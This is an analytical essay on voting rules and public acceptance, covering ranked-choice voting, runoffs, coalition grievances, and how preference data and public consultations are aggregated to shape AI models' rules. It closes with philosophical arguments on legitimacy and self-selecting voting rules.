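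Cerrone and McClintock (2023), in *Come‐from‐behind victories under ranked‐choice voting and runoff*, used a survey experiment to test how American voters react to come-from-behind victories. These victories significantly reduced satisfaction under ranked-choice voting and had a weaker effect under a runoff. Their brief *Ranked-Choice Voting, Runoff, and Democracy* adds that voters were not dissatisfied when a candidate won under plurality without a majority. People therefore seem to accept the plurality winner, whom most of the nine voters like least, and to resent a come-from-behind winner whom a majority prefers to that candidate.

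Cerrone and McClintock attribute this to status quo bias, since Americans are used to seeing the leader win. Losing a lead may also hurt more than never having had one. In a runoff, everyone votes again knowing who the finalists are, so a comeback looks like a new decision by the voters. Under ranked-choice voting, the comeback happens during the count, where voters can't see it. Either explanation could hold without American voters being hostile to majorities, as long as they treat the first count as the real result.

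If so, what officials publish may affect how losers react. An approval ballot doesn't show which candidate a voter likes best, so the results can't show that a first-choice leader lost. Borda ballots do show first choices, and B wins the nine-voter election under the Borda count with only two of them. A's supporters could feel cheated if a newspaper printed the first choices beside the result. Nobody in the experiment voted under either rule, so this is a prediction.

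Real elections may provoke less resentment than the experiment suggests. In the 2025 mayoral election in St Paul, Minnesota, Kaohly Her narrowly trailed the incumbent, Melvin Carter, on first choices but won after transfers, according to FairVote's *Election Day 2025*. FairVote, a campaign group, calls the contest relatively positive, and the two candidates campaigned together on election day for a local ballot measure. Supporters of a candidate who is friendly with the winner probably find defeat easier to accept. A win by the first-choice leader can also cause a bitter dispute. Mary Peltola led on first choices in Alaska in 2022, and Republicans still blamed the rule for her victory.

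Coalition bargaining can produce a similar grievance under proportional representation, because people often think the largest party has a right to govern. Among the FPÖ's voters in Austria, 33 per cent were satisfied with democracy before the 2024 election, 29 per cent after their party came first, and 21 per cent once it was left out of government. About half of those who were still satisfied after the election had become dissatisfied by March 2025. These voters were more likely to become dissatisfied if they thought it unfair to exclude the strongest party, and less likely if they believed in accepting even unfavourable outcomes of coalition talks.

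The case for their grievance is weak. More than 70 per cent of voters had chosen other parties, and the FPÖ had its own chance to form a government in early 2025, but its talks with the conservatives failed. After the 1999 election, the FPÖ had joined the third-placed conservatives to keep the first-placed Social Democrats out of government. But satisfaction had already dropped after the FPÖ won the most votes and before anyone had excluded it, so bargaining was not the only cause. Partheymüller and Kritzinger found that voters who doubted the honesty of the election were more likely to become dissatisfied at that stage.

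First past the post can give losers a stronger complaint. In New Zealand, Labour won more votes than the National Party in 1978 and 1981, but National won more seats and governed both times. In Austria, parties that together represented a majority of voters kept the largest party out of government, whereas Labour's supporters lost to a party with fewer votes. The 1978 and 1981 results helped build the case for the proportional system that New Zealanders adopted in 1993.

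## What participants think of the methods used to combine public input on AI

People disagree about matters such as how a chatbot should discuss politics, so whoever collects their views on how an AI system should behave has to combine them somehow. The people who give those views seldom get a count they can check, and some don't know that anyone is counting their views. By contrast, Labour's supporters in New Zealand could see they had a grievance because officials published the votes and seats.

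Participants can like taking part in a process that combines public input on AI, and think their input mattered, without accepting how it was counted. Researchers have collected less evidence on whether participants accept the counting method than on the other two opinions.

### A vote the voters may not notice

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect people's judgements mainly as comparisons. An annotator, often a paid worker, reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict these choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure acts as a voting rule whenever annotators disagree. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that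 can give each answer any score, the procedure would rank answers exactly as a Borda count does.

The reward model uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict how many annotators will prefer one to the other. When it fits the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted chance of beating a randomly chosen rival equals its actual chance, and answers with a higher chance always get higher scores. That chance is the answer's Borda count divided by its number of comparisons. If the three options in the nine-voter example were answers, B would win 11 of its 18 comparisons (nine voters, two rivals) and A and C would win 8 each, matching their Borda points.

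Developers often record only which answer the majority preferred. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat by majority. B would still come first, but C would come second instead of tying with A. An annotator who marks pairs of answers can't tell which rule the developers are using.

Near-copies can also distort the Borda count. Suppose the nine people also judge A2, which makes the same point as A in slightly clumsier words, so everyone ranks it just below A.

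| Answer | Borda points without A2 | Borda points with A2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 17 |
| B | 11 | 16 |
| C | 8 | 13 |
| A2 | | 8 |

A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind and five of the nine people still prefer both B and C to it. Near-copies are common in AI training because a language model usually writes the candidate answers and may produce many versions of one answer and few of another. The result can then depend on how many versions of each answer the model happened to produce.

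The WeBuildAI project, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, used a Borda count for a service that transports donated food. According to *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), each stakeholder had a component that ranked the possible decisions, and the Borda count combined the rankings. Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident that their own models represented their beliefs. This finding is only about the individual models. A volunteer driver could trust her own model completely and still object that the Borda count let a compromise beat the option most people ranked first.

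*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* suggests using the same method for AI systems assembled from parts that different people contribute, and that a contributor's vote could depend on how much they contributed. The researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally, so their contributors have not yet been able to judge such a vote from experience.

### How public statements became a chatbot's rules

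Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the best-documented public process at an AI company. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles that a language model learns to follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers told them the result would be rules for training a chatbot.

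Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and statements they considered offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. Polis sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern, one nearly twice the size of the other. To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that would agree with each statement by the estimated share of the other. They used this score, which they call group-aware consensus, to prevent a large group from overriding a small one.

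Suppose 65 per cent of participants are in the larger group.

| Statement | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. If both groups agreed equally, a statement needed about 85 per cent support in each. A statement that 80 per cent of each group supported would have failed, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority. Participants who passed on a statement also lowered its score, because the formula counts only agreement. Those who passed because they were unsure may not have realised this.

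The researchers set the cut-off to match Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly because they were more confident that training would work with a list of similar length. They acknowledge that they could have chosen another threshold, or kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

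These choices probably affected borderline statements more than widely supported ones. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points, so many statements would have passed under almost any rule. A participant who was happy with the final list was therefore not necessarily endorsing the formula.

The website included a feedback form, but the results that Huang and colleagues discuss are about the statements and the model. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Separate paid raters found little difference between the models' answers. Huang and colleagues argue that the process was a step towards fairness because every participant could vote and contribute statements on equal terms, but finding out whether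 participants agreed would require asking them about the formula.

### An experiment that varied the voting method

In 2023 OpenAI announced grants of $100,000 each for ten experiments in democratic input to AI, and the teams gathered and combined opinions in different ways. In 2025 it asked about a thousand people to judge possible answers to value-laden questions and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI then decided which disagreements should change the document and was not bound by a voting rule.

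One of the grants went to Inclusive.AI, a platform where people discuss how a model should behave and then vote on changes. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) used it for an experiment that varied how votes were counted and asked participants to judge the process. The 114 participants, all American users of generative AI, watched a clip from a 2020 presidential debate and read a description of it by OpenAI's GPT-4. They discussed the description with a chatbot and with each other, then spread tokens over four options: keep the model as it was, have it give more specific facts, let it learn from users' feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

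The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups, each combining a voting rule with a distribution of tokens. Under weighted voting, each token counted as one vote. Under quadratic voting, as in the Swiss survey of municipal decisions, the number of votes was the square root of the number of tokens. Either all participants held the same number of tokens, or a fifth of them, representing early adopters of a technology, held four fifths of the tokens.

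The square root makes a large difference when people have unequal numbers of tokens. Suppose six early adopters have 400 tokens each, 24 other people have 25 each, and each person puts all their tokens on a single option.

| | Votes of one early adopter | Votes of one other person | Early adopters' share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting | 400 | 25 | 80% |
| Quadratic voting | 20 | 5 | 50% |

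Participants rated the voting process from 1 to 5. The next table shows the average ratings and how the average participant split their tokens between the two most popular options.

| Group | Rating of the process | Tokens for more facts | Tokens for emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 3.89 | 43% | 26% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 4.17 | 33% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 3.96 | 39% | 29% |
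| Weighted, unequal tokens | 3.93 | 40% | 24% |

Most participants were satisfied whichever method they used, but Sharma and colleagues conclude that quadratic voting with equal tokens did the most for trust because it reduced concerns about unexpected outcomes by a statistically significant amount. However, participants who used that method gave the process the lowest average rating of the four groups. The questionnaire's statement about unexpected outcomes also mentioned how voting power was distributed, so the answers can't be read as opinions of the square-root rule alone.

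Equal tokens had a clearer effect, raising agreement with statements about political equality by about 0.8 points. But one of those statements was that wealthy people have no more political influence than ordinary citizens, and participants may have thought it was about American politics.

The questionnaire included the statement "I found the voting method (Weighted ranking/Quadratic) fair", but Sharma and colleagues don't discuss the answers to it separately. In written comments, some Democrats described quadratic voting as fair, some Republicans found the process complex, and some independents worried about fairness and transparency. Because so few people made each comment, the researchers warn against treating these as broader political differences.

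In all four groups, participants gave most of their tokens to the same options in the same order, so they had little reason to think that another method would have produced a different winner. Each participant also used only one method. This avoids the fixed order that complicated the Zurich comparison of ballots, but the ratings measure only how satisfied people were with their method, not which method they would choose. The experiment also left out single-choice and approval voting because more methods would have required more participants.

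Many participants thought the method let them express themselves, but several doubted that anyone would act on the result and wanted government guidelines to make developers comply. A participant can be satisfied with taking part and accept the count, yet still think their input didn't matter.

### When every decision goes against the participant

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether people accept decisions they oppose. Their 181 American participants voted on three workplace policies rather than on AI behaviour, but the researchers used AI to collect and display opinions, as companies might when consulting the public. The proposals were a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong priority for domestic applicants over foreign ones.

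The experiment varied two features independently. About half the participants first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives, work and opinions. About half saw a display of other people's views after voting. In the display, a small figure represented each person interviewed, and its position showed an AI model's prediction of how strongly that person would support the proposal. These participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could read excerpts and hear the person's voice.

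Finally, the researchers showed every participant a decision that went against their position and said it came from a majority vote. They selected profiles whose average support matched that decision, so supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse.

The table shows the effects on four measures, in standard deviations. The second column is the sum of the first column and the estimated interaction between the two features.

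| Measure | Display, without an interview | Display, after an interview | Interview, without the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood how decisions came about | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Trusted the process | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Willing to abide by the decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The display clearly increased trust and understanding among people who had not been interviewed. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decisions was about half as large and only weakly significant (p = 0.06). Agreement with one statement used in that measure, "Even if I disagreed with certain proposal decisions, I would still adhere to them", changed by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, while willingness to abide by the specific decisions rose by 0.88. The Swedish experiments also found that a better process improved opinions of the process more than acceptance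 of the result.

The interview made people feel more heard but had little effect on most other measures, including trust and willingness to abide by decisions. Agreement with "I felt heard during this process" rose by two points on the seven-point scale. Agreement that their input was valuable also rose, but that increase could have been due to chance.

The display also increased trust much less among people who had been interviewed, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and reacted more strongly to losing. If so, a company that interviews people at length before ignoring their preferences may gain less trust than one that only shows them what others think. The four groups had only 42 to 48 members each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

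These gains in trust came from results that the researchers had arranged. Agreement that the votes were legitimate rose by about 1.5 points among people who saw the display, although the announced majority was not a real count and the display gave them no way to check it. One of the 22 participants interviewed afterwards said the percentages had seemed unreal to them until they heard their own recording and decided that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers had chosen them to fit the outcome. Another participant, who had not seen the display, suspected that the process was "rigged".

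Some participants also did not consider majority support a sufficient reason. One complained that the only explanation offered was that most people supported the proposal. "That's not a reason," said the participant, who wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. Others asked for a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed, or for a chance to revise it. But another participant thought the result was fair because the majority wanted it, and a few considered compliance a duty.

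Such remarks don't show that people would prefer a different voting rule. Every participant had the same majority rule, and each proposal could only pass or fail, so the common rules would have produced the same results. The participant who wanted reasons might have made the same complaint under any of them. The study tests procedural justice theory's claims about explanations and respect, but provides almost no evidence of what people think of counting methods.

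### Why election evidence transfers poorly

Most people have voted in an election, or at least understand that the candidate with more votes usually wins, but hardly anyone has encountered group-aware consensus or a reward model. The Zurich and American experiments suggest that explaining these methods could raise or lower support for them.

Much of the counting also relies on statistical estimates. In the process at Anthropic, participants voted on about 38 statements each on average, so the researchers had to estimate each group's support for a statement from the minority who had seen it. Software decided who belonged to which group. In Fulay and colleagues' display, the AI's predictions put people on the correct side of a proposal 82 per cent of the time. Participants could correct their own position, but some still worried that AI would change their words or lean towards one ideology.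 Someone who distrusts a prediction would need to inspect the model and its data, rather than demand a recount as a voter could in an election.

Organisers can involve participants in the count. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a citizens' committee that shared out a budget with a variant of equal shares. Its members set part of the rule as well as voting under it. They first agreed on the areas in which projects should have an effect and divided points among them, which helped determine the projects the algorithm could fund. Huang and colleagues took a step in this direction by publishing their anonymised votes and code, which would let anyone compare the constitution produced by group-aware consensus with the one a simple majority would have produced. Researchers could show both versions to people whose statements appear in only one of them, and ask which count was fairer.

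It is also hard for participants to know whether they have lost, and losers' consent means little if nobody can tell who the losers are. A voter learns who won, but a person who proposed a principle to Anthropic would have to find it in a list of merged and reworded statements, then work out whether the chatbot follows it. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution, and they left the model to handle conflicts between principles. Compliance also can't show acceptance, since users can't disobey a chatbot's constitution. Their acceptance would show in whether they keep using the chatbot, but many people use one because an employer or a school chose it.

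Finally, most of the people affected never take part. In Aarau, only about 12 per cent of eligible residents voted on the town's projects, but the rest could have. Decisions about chatbots affect hundreds of millions of people, and only 1,002 took part in the process at Anthropic. They were all American, and the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The researchers expected the exclusion to cause little bias because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by then, but about two in five had not.

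Pournaras considers using AI to estimate how abstainers would have voted, as a remedy for low turnout. He reports that errors in these estimates affect the result less under methods such as equal shares than under the standard count. That is a reason to prefer equal shares if a town uses estimates, but it doesn't show that abstainers would accept a machine voting for them. We also can't infer their approval from that of participants, since people who take part are probably more interested to begin with.

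In Fulay and colleagues' study, one participant voted on the proposals without having an interview, then listened to recordings of people who had. Everyone had one vote, but this participant felt that, for those interviewed, being able to speak "gave meat to their vote".

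## Should public acceptance outweigh the theorists' criteria?

Anyone who sets up a vote has to choose a counting method, and the one that does best on the theorists' criteria may not be the one the public most readily accepts. In most public consultations on AI, the organisers have made this choice themselves.

1. Every voting rule breaks some reasonable axiom, so the axioms alone cannot settle which rule to use.
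2. A group decision needs the acceptance of the people it binds.
3. Whether people accept a decision depends on its perceived legitimacy.
4. Voting rules differ in perceived legitimacy.
5. Therefore public acceptance should decide which rule to use.

Ambuehl and Bernheim mention in a footnote the similar view that policy makers in a representative democracy arguably ought to defer to citizens' judgements about how to combine preferences.

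The conclusion leaves open how much acceptance should count. Acceptance could serve only to break ties between rules that do equally well on the theorists' criteria. It could set a minimum, excluding any rule that too few people accept and leaving the criteria to decide among the rest. Or it could override the criteria, so that the most accepted rule wins however badly it does on them.

### Every rule has faults, but not equal ones

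In the nine-voter example, plurality elects A, which loses to both B and C head to head. The Borda count never elects an option that loses to every other option, so anyone who cares about avoiding that outcome has a reason to prefer it to plurality, regardless of public opinion.

Theorists can also compare the range of preferences over which each rule satisfies the axioms. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) cites a proof by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin that majority comparison satisfies five axioms over a larger class of preferences than any other rule. These axioms require a rule to treat voters alike and options alike, never choose an option if everyone prefers another, ignore third options when comparing two, and produce a clear winner. But the result depends on which axioms Dasgupta and Maskin chose. Most of the Zurich students, for example, broke the axiom about third options.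 Axioms can therefore eliminate some rules, but choosing among the rest requires a judgement about which axioms matter most.

In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Penn argue that this judgement need not be arbitrary. Even if every choice can conflict with some reasonable principle, a decision is legitimate if its makers can support it with reasons drawn from the principles they claim to follow. In the nine-voter example, the reason for choosing B is that a majority prefers it to each rival. Supporters of A can say that more people put it first, but they have no good answer for the five voters who prefer either of the other options to A. On this account, public trust in plurality would not be enough to justify electing A, because plurality's defenders would still need to explain why first choices should count for so much.

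### Whether acceptance makes a rule rightful

Acceptance matters in practice because a decision that nobody follows achieves little. The more interesting argument for requiring it is moral, that it is wrong to bind people by a method they reject.

Max Weber's account of legitimacy cannot show that public acceptance should outweigh the theorists' criteria, because it only describes what people believe. Weber thought people could see a system as legitimate because of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. By that measure, a voting rule that people follow because their grandparents did is as legitimate as one they have examined and approved. Beetham's test is stricter because it requires an institution to meet people's own standards, and trust in plurality voting is not enough to show that it does.

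Other philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give acceptance only a limited role in legitimacy. John Locke thought that political authority required consent, but that an authority that broke natural law became illegitimate even if people had consented to it. Allen Buchanan defines legitimacy as meeting a minimum standard of justice, so a popular institution can still be illegitimate. Tommie Shelby points out that oppressed minorities often deny the legitimacy of institutions because they rightly see the social order as unjust.

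A majority can approve a rule that harms a minority. In the earlier example of a town with 60 northerners and 40 southerners, the whole budget went to the north under the greedy count. If residents voted for the counting method that served their interests, the greedy count would win 60 to 40, and the same majority would decide both the budget and the rule for dividing it.

Philip Pettit's account gives public acceptance more weight. He holds that a state can have a just social order and still be illegitimate if it imposes that order in the wrong way. If he is right, theorists who forced the best voting rule on an unwilling public might be acting illegitimately even if the rule was just. This supports requiring a minimum level of public acceptance, but not choosing the most popular rule, because using people's second choice doesn't impose a rule they reject.

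Joseph Raz's account of authority gives the theorists a better argument. He thinks an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. A voter who wants a winner most people can tolerate might therefore do better with a rule she distrusts than with the one she would have picked. But this requires voters to use the rule roughly as its designers intended. If they think the count is a trick, they may stay at home or vote tactically, and the rule may then elect someone few people wanted.

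Philosophers also disagree about how much authority expertise gives anyone. Politika's interview with Fabienne Peter, *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, describes the role of expertise in justifying political decisions as a key question in one of her projects. In *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009), she argues that legitimacy depends on whether citizens can take part in decisions on fair terms, rather than on whether the decisions are correct. On that view, voting theorists can advise the public, but knowing more about voting rules does not entitle them to choose one for everybody else.

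### How much acceptance depends on the rule

Perceived legitimacy affects whether people accept a decision, but in the Swedish experiments the result itself mattered more. It is also hard to say which voting rule people consider most legitimate, because researchers get different answers to different questions. Swiss respondents rated a majority vote about as highly as a vote by ranking, Americans preferred a single vote to a ranked ballot, and students in Zurich mostly rejected the winners that plurality would elect.

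Even a clear preference may have little to do with fairness. People may prefer the rule that helps their party or the one they have always used. Organisers can also influence what people think. In the experiment on workplace policies, showing participants other people's opinions increased their belief that the votes were legitimate, although the researchers had made up those opinions. If acceptance alone decided which rule to use, an organiser could justify a bad rule by presenting it well.

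A defender of public opinion could answer that theorists have interests and habits too, and that some of them compare voting rules while promoting one they invented. And supporters of a small party may dislike first past the post for selfish reasons and still be right that it is unfair. These problems are therefore a reason to ask the public better questions rather than to ignore the answers. Ideally, people would be asked after they have seen what each rule does but before they know who will gain.

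### Public opinion as evidence about fairness

Adam Swift's *Public opinion and political philosophy* (1999) discusses why philosophers and social scientists who study justice tend to think each other's work irrelevant. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Swift suggests that philosophers can help opinion researchers, for example by identifying inconsistency in what people believe. It is less obvious how opinion research can help philosophers, because a survey can show what most people believe but not whether it is true.

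Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, defends a limited use of public opinion. In reflective equilibrium, a method of moral reasoning, a philosopher compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises both until they fit together. Baderin argues that the public should contribute the judgements about cases. Philosophers' own judgements are less useful for testing a principle, because philosophers who already accept the principle may judge cases to fit it, while the public usually has no such commitment.

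The political philosopher David Miller wants a theory of justice to state more clearly and systematically the principles that people already hold, and he is less concerned with their reactions to particular cases. Baderin doubts that most people have principles of the kind Miller needs. People's principles may also contradict their judgments about cases. In a study she cites, people rejected the principle that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, but when they read about particular people who did better only because of natural talent, they tended to say that those people deserved more.

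For voting rules, Miller's approach would mean asking people what they think a fair rule should do. Their answers may not match their views of actual rules. In the 2020 American experiment, about half the participants cared strongly about majority winners, yet participants rated plurality as the fairer rule. Baderin's approach would mean showing people rankings and asking who should win, which is what the Zurich students were asked. Few of them knew any voting theory, so they were unlikely to be defending a favourite rule, which by Baderin's argument makes their judgements more useful. Ambuehl and Bernheim also decided against asking people to endorse axioms, partly because Arrow's theorem suggests that people might accept a set of axioms that no rule can satisfy.

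Baderin does not think philosophers should adopt whatever the public believes. In her view, philosophers can revise a judgement about a case if it conflicts with enough other judgements and principles. She also rejects the argument that political theory should follow public opinion for the sake of legitimacy. The economists Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert, who reviewed questionnaire studies of justice in *Empirical Social Choice* (2012), similarly treat the results as a way to test theorists' intuitions and learn which norms people might support in practice, not as proof that a norm is right because most people hold it. The Zurich results therefore weaken the case for plurality, but they can't establish that a near-negative scoring rule is the fairest.

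### Choosing a rule by a rule

Even if public acceptance should decide, working out which rule the public accepts most requires another voting rule. In the 2012 French survey, ranked-choice voting comes first if we count people's favourite rules by plurality, but another counting method might favour a rule that more people liked second best.

In 1962, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised the problem that a group needs a rule to choose its voting rule, then a rule to choose that one, and so on without end. One way out is to find a voting rule that would choose itself. Semih Koray proposed this test in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, assuming that people rank voting rules by the winners they produce. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example with 19 voters.

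| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | A | C | D |
| 5 | C | A | B | D |
| 6 | D | B | A | C |

The Borda count elects A, Condorcet's rule elects B, the two-round runoff elects C and plurality elects D. Suppose the 19 voters have to choose among these four rules. The six who like D best will rank plurality first, Condorcet's rule second, the Borda count third and the runoff last. The other voters will also rank the rules by the options they elect. A plurality vote will then choose plurality, a Borda count will choose the Borda count, and the same is true of the other two. All four rules pass the test, so it doesn't help the group choose between them.

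Countries usually compare only two rules at a time, as Britain did in its 2011 referendum. With two options, all four rules amount to a majority vote. Ten of the 19 voters prefer B to A, ten prefer B to C and 13 prefer B to D, so a majority would replace any of the other rules with Condorcet's. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves a general version of this. When one option beats each of the others head to head, Condorcet's rule is the only one that always survives a choice between two rules, among rules that treat voters alike, treat options alike and elect any option that everyone ranks first. But a choice between two rules is itself a majority vote, so it isn't surprising that it favours a rule based on majorities. Hardly any of the Zurich students chose winners as Condorcet's rule would.

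The test is harder to pass if there may be no Condorcet winner. Koray proved that if voters can have any rankings, and a rule must choose itself over any rivals that treat options alike, then a dictatorship is the only rule that elects a unanimous favourite and always passes. Koray and Slinko think this is too demanding, because the rivals include absurd rules that no society would use. They suggest that a constitution could first exclude unacceptable rules, such as those that sometimes elect an option when everybody prefers another, and they show that some rules other than dictatorship then pass. However, the Borda count, the runoff and plurality would not be excluded on that ground, and the 19 voters would still give them up for Condorcet's rule. The group would also need a way to decide which rules to exclude.

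These models assume that people care only about the winners a rule produces. Koray and Slinko mention an alternative by Houy, in which people value rules for their own sake. Someone might oppose dictatorship, for example, even if it would benefit them. This matters for the argument about acceptance because respect for a rule may affect whether people accept its results, win or lose.

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study rules that differ only in how many votes are needed to change the status quo. They call a rule self-stable if, under that rule, there would never be enough votes to replace it. In one example, a group of ten has four conservatives, who each have a 1 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, and six reformers, who each have a 99 per cent chance. The reformers want a threshold of four votes and the conservatives want eight. If the group starts with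 a simple majority of six, the reformers can lower the threshold to four, but the four conservatives then have enough votes to raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable, because the six reformers cannot change them alone.

Barbera and Jackson propose a separate rule for changing the rules. If the group makes ordinary decisions by simple majority but needs seven votes to change that rule, neither side can change it. They prove that at least one stable combination of the two rules always exists. This ends the regress in practice, but a rule may survive only because its opponents are one vote short, and Barbera and Jackson make clear that they are not trying to show which constitutions are better.

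The majority required to change a voting rule can matter as much as public opinion. In 2000 Californians lowered the majority needed to pass school bonds from two thirds to 55 per cent, with only 53.4 per cent of the vote. In British Columbia in 2005, a proposal for a proportional system won a larger share of the vote but failed because it faced a higher threshold.

Which rule is most accepted can depend on how we count. This is a serious problem for the view that acceptance should override other criteria, because that view needs a single most accepted rule. It is less of a problem if we use acceptance to break a tie between two rules, because the familiar methods then all amount to a majority vote. If we require a minimum level of acceptance, we can ask about each rule separately, but someone still has to decide how much support is enough.

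### Three hard cases

Suppose 100 residents vote on a town project, and 45 want a swimming pool while 55 want a park. The ballot lists two nearly identical parks, which get 30 and 25 votes. The pool wins under plurality because the park vote is split, while a park would win under ranked-choice voting. Suppose also that 80 residents say they trust plurality and only 55 would accept ranked-choice voting. If acceptance overrides other criteria, the town should keep plurality. If acceptance only breaks ties between rules that do equally well on other criteria, the town should switch, because ranked-choice voting does better here by avoiding the split. The town should also switch if a rule only needs to be accepted by at least half the residents, since ranked-choice voting meets that minimum.

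I would want to know whether the 80 residents had ever seen plurality fail in this way.

If the voters saw the result and thought a park should have won, plurality would fail by their own standards, and their trust in it would be a weak reason to keep it. If they still preferred plurality, they might have a reason the theorists' criteria miss, such as wanting a count that anyone can check. The town could also keep plurality and merge similar proposals before the vote, but that would give a lot of power to whoever decides which proposals are similar.

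With three candidates, the two-round runoff and ranked-choice voting do about equally well on the theorists' criteria, but Americans in Cerrone and McClintock's experiment resented a come-from-behind winner more under ranked-choice voting. If a town considers the rules otherwise equal, that resentment is a good reason to choose the runoff. In practice they rarely are, since a runoff may require a second trip to the polls.

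The reason for the distrust also matters. If people distrust a rule because they wrongly believe officials can't recount the ballots, the town should first try to correct the mistake. If they distrust it because it recently elected someone from an ethnic minority, using their opinion even to break a tie between rules would reward prejudice.

New Zealanders turned against their proportional system soon after they first used it but later voted to keep it. A required minimum level of public acceptance might have ruled the system out in the late 1990s and allowed it in 2011. People can come to support almost any rule through habit, so later support can't justify a government's decision to impose even a good rule and wait for people to like it.

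New Zealand had a better justification, because voters approved the system before they used it and later had a chance to reject it. Other places could set the date of the second vote in advance, so that the parties that gain from the new rule can't pick a convenient time. The first vote would still need a threshold, and a high one would prevent many rules from being tried.

### Applying the argument to public input on AI

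Public acceptance is easiest to use as a tie-breaker between rules for combining public input on AI. Many of the statements in Anthropic's process would have passed under almost any rule. When two rules produce similar lists and neither is clearly better on other grounds, the organisers could use the one that participants find fairer.

Requiring a minimum level of public acceptance would take more work. The organisers would have to explain the count before asking people whether they accept it, and include people who use the system but did not take part. They would also have to look at minorities separately, because a method can seem fair to most people and still leave a minority with almost no influence.

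*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for systems that repeatedly rank things, such as possible recipients of donated food. Each person chooses how much weight the system should give each feature, and the usual method is to average everyone's weights. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose one set of weights and 40 per cent choose exactly the opposite. The average is then a scaled-down version of the majority's weights, so the system ranks recipients exactly as the majority would. Although everyone's weights count equally, it ranks every pair of recipients against the minority's wishes, however long it runs.

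Baharav and colleagues propose averaging the directions of the weights instead. The two groups' directions are 180 degrees apart, and the average direction is 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 degrees from the minority's. Under certain assumptions about the items, the system then agrees with the majority on 60 per cent of pairs and with the minority on 40 per cent. The two kinds of average gave similar results in three real datasets, where people's weights were similar, and differed greatly only when the researchers selected data with more disagreement. Even then, an overall approval rating might not reveal the problem, since the 60 per cent have no reason to complain about the ordinary average.

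The strongest objection to letting public acceptance override other criteria is that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that if people with bad values negotiate the rules for an AI system, a fair procedure may endorse those values. Where bribery is normal, for example, a system that follows local preferences might help people arrange bribes. They propose that a system must always be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and that public preferences should decide only among options that meet these requirements.

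This limits what the public can decide, but Kazeev and Phan also defend the floor by appealing to what people want. They argue that people say they value honesty and accuracy in AI but often reward answers that agree with them. The floor is meant to protect what people want on reflection from what they reward in the moment. This argument is close to Beetham's idea of judging an institution by people's own standards, and it is better than arguing that experts know best.

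The floor does not avoid the difficulty, however, because somebody has to decide what it contains, and people disagree about what honesty and lawfulness require. Laws can also be bad. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that some governments require AI models to endorse particular claims, in which case a developer may have to break the floor's rules on accuracy and honesty or leave the market. A developer could let the public change the floor, but only by a larger majority than other decisions need, as many constitutions do. That would protect the floor from narrow majorities, but it would also make any mistakes in the developer's original version harder to correct.
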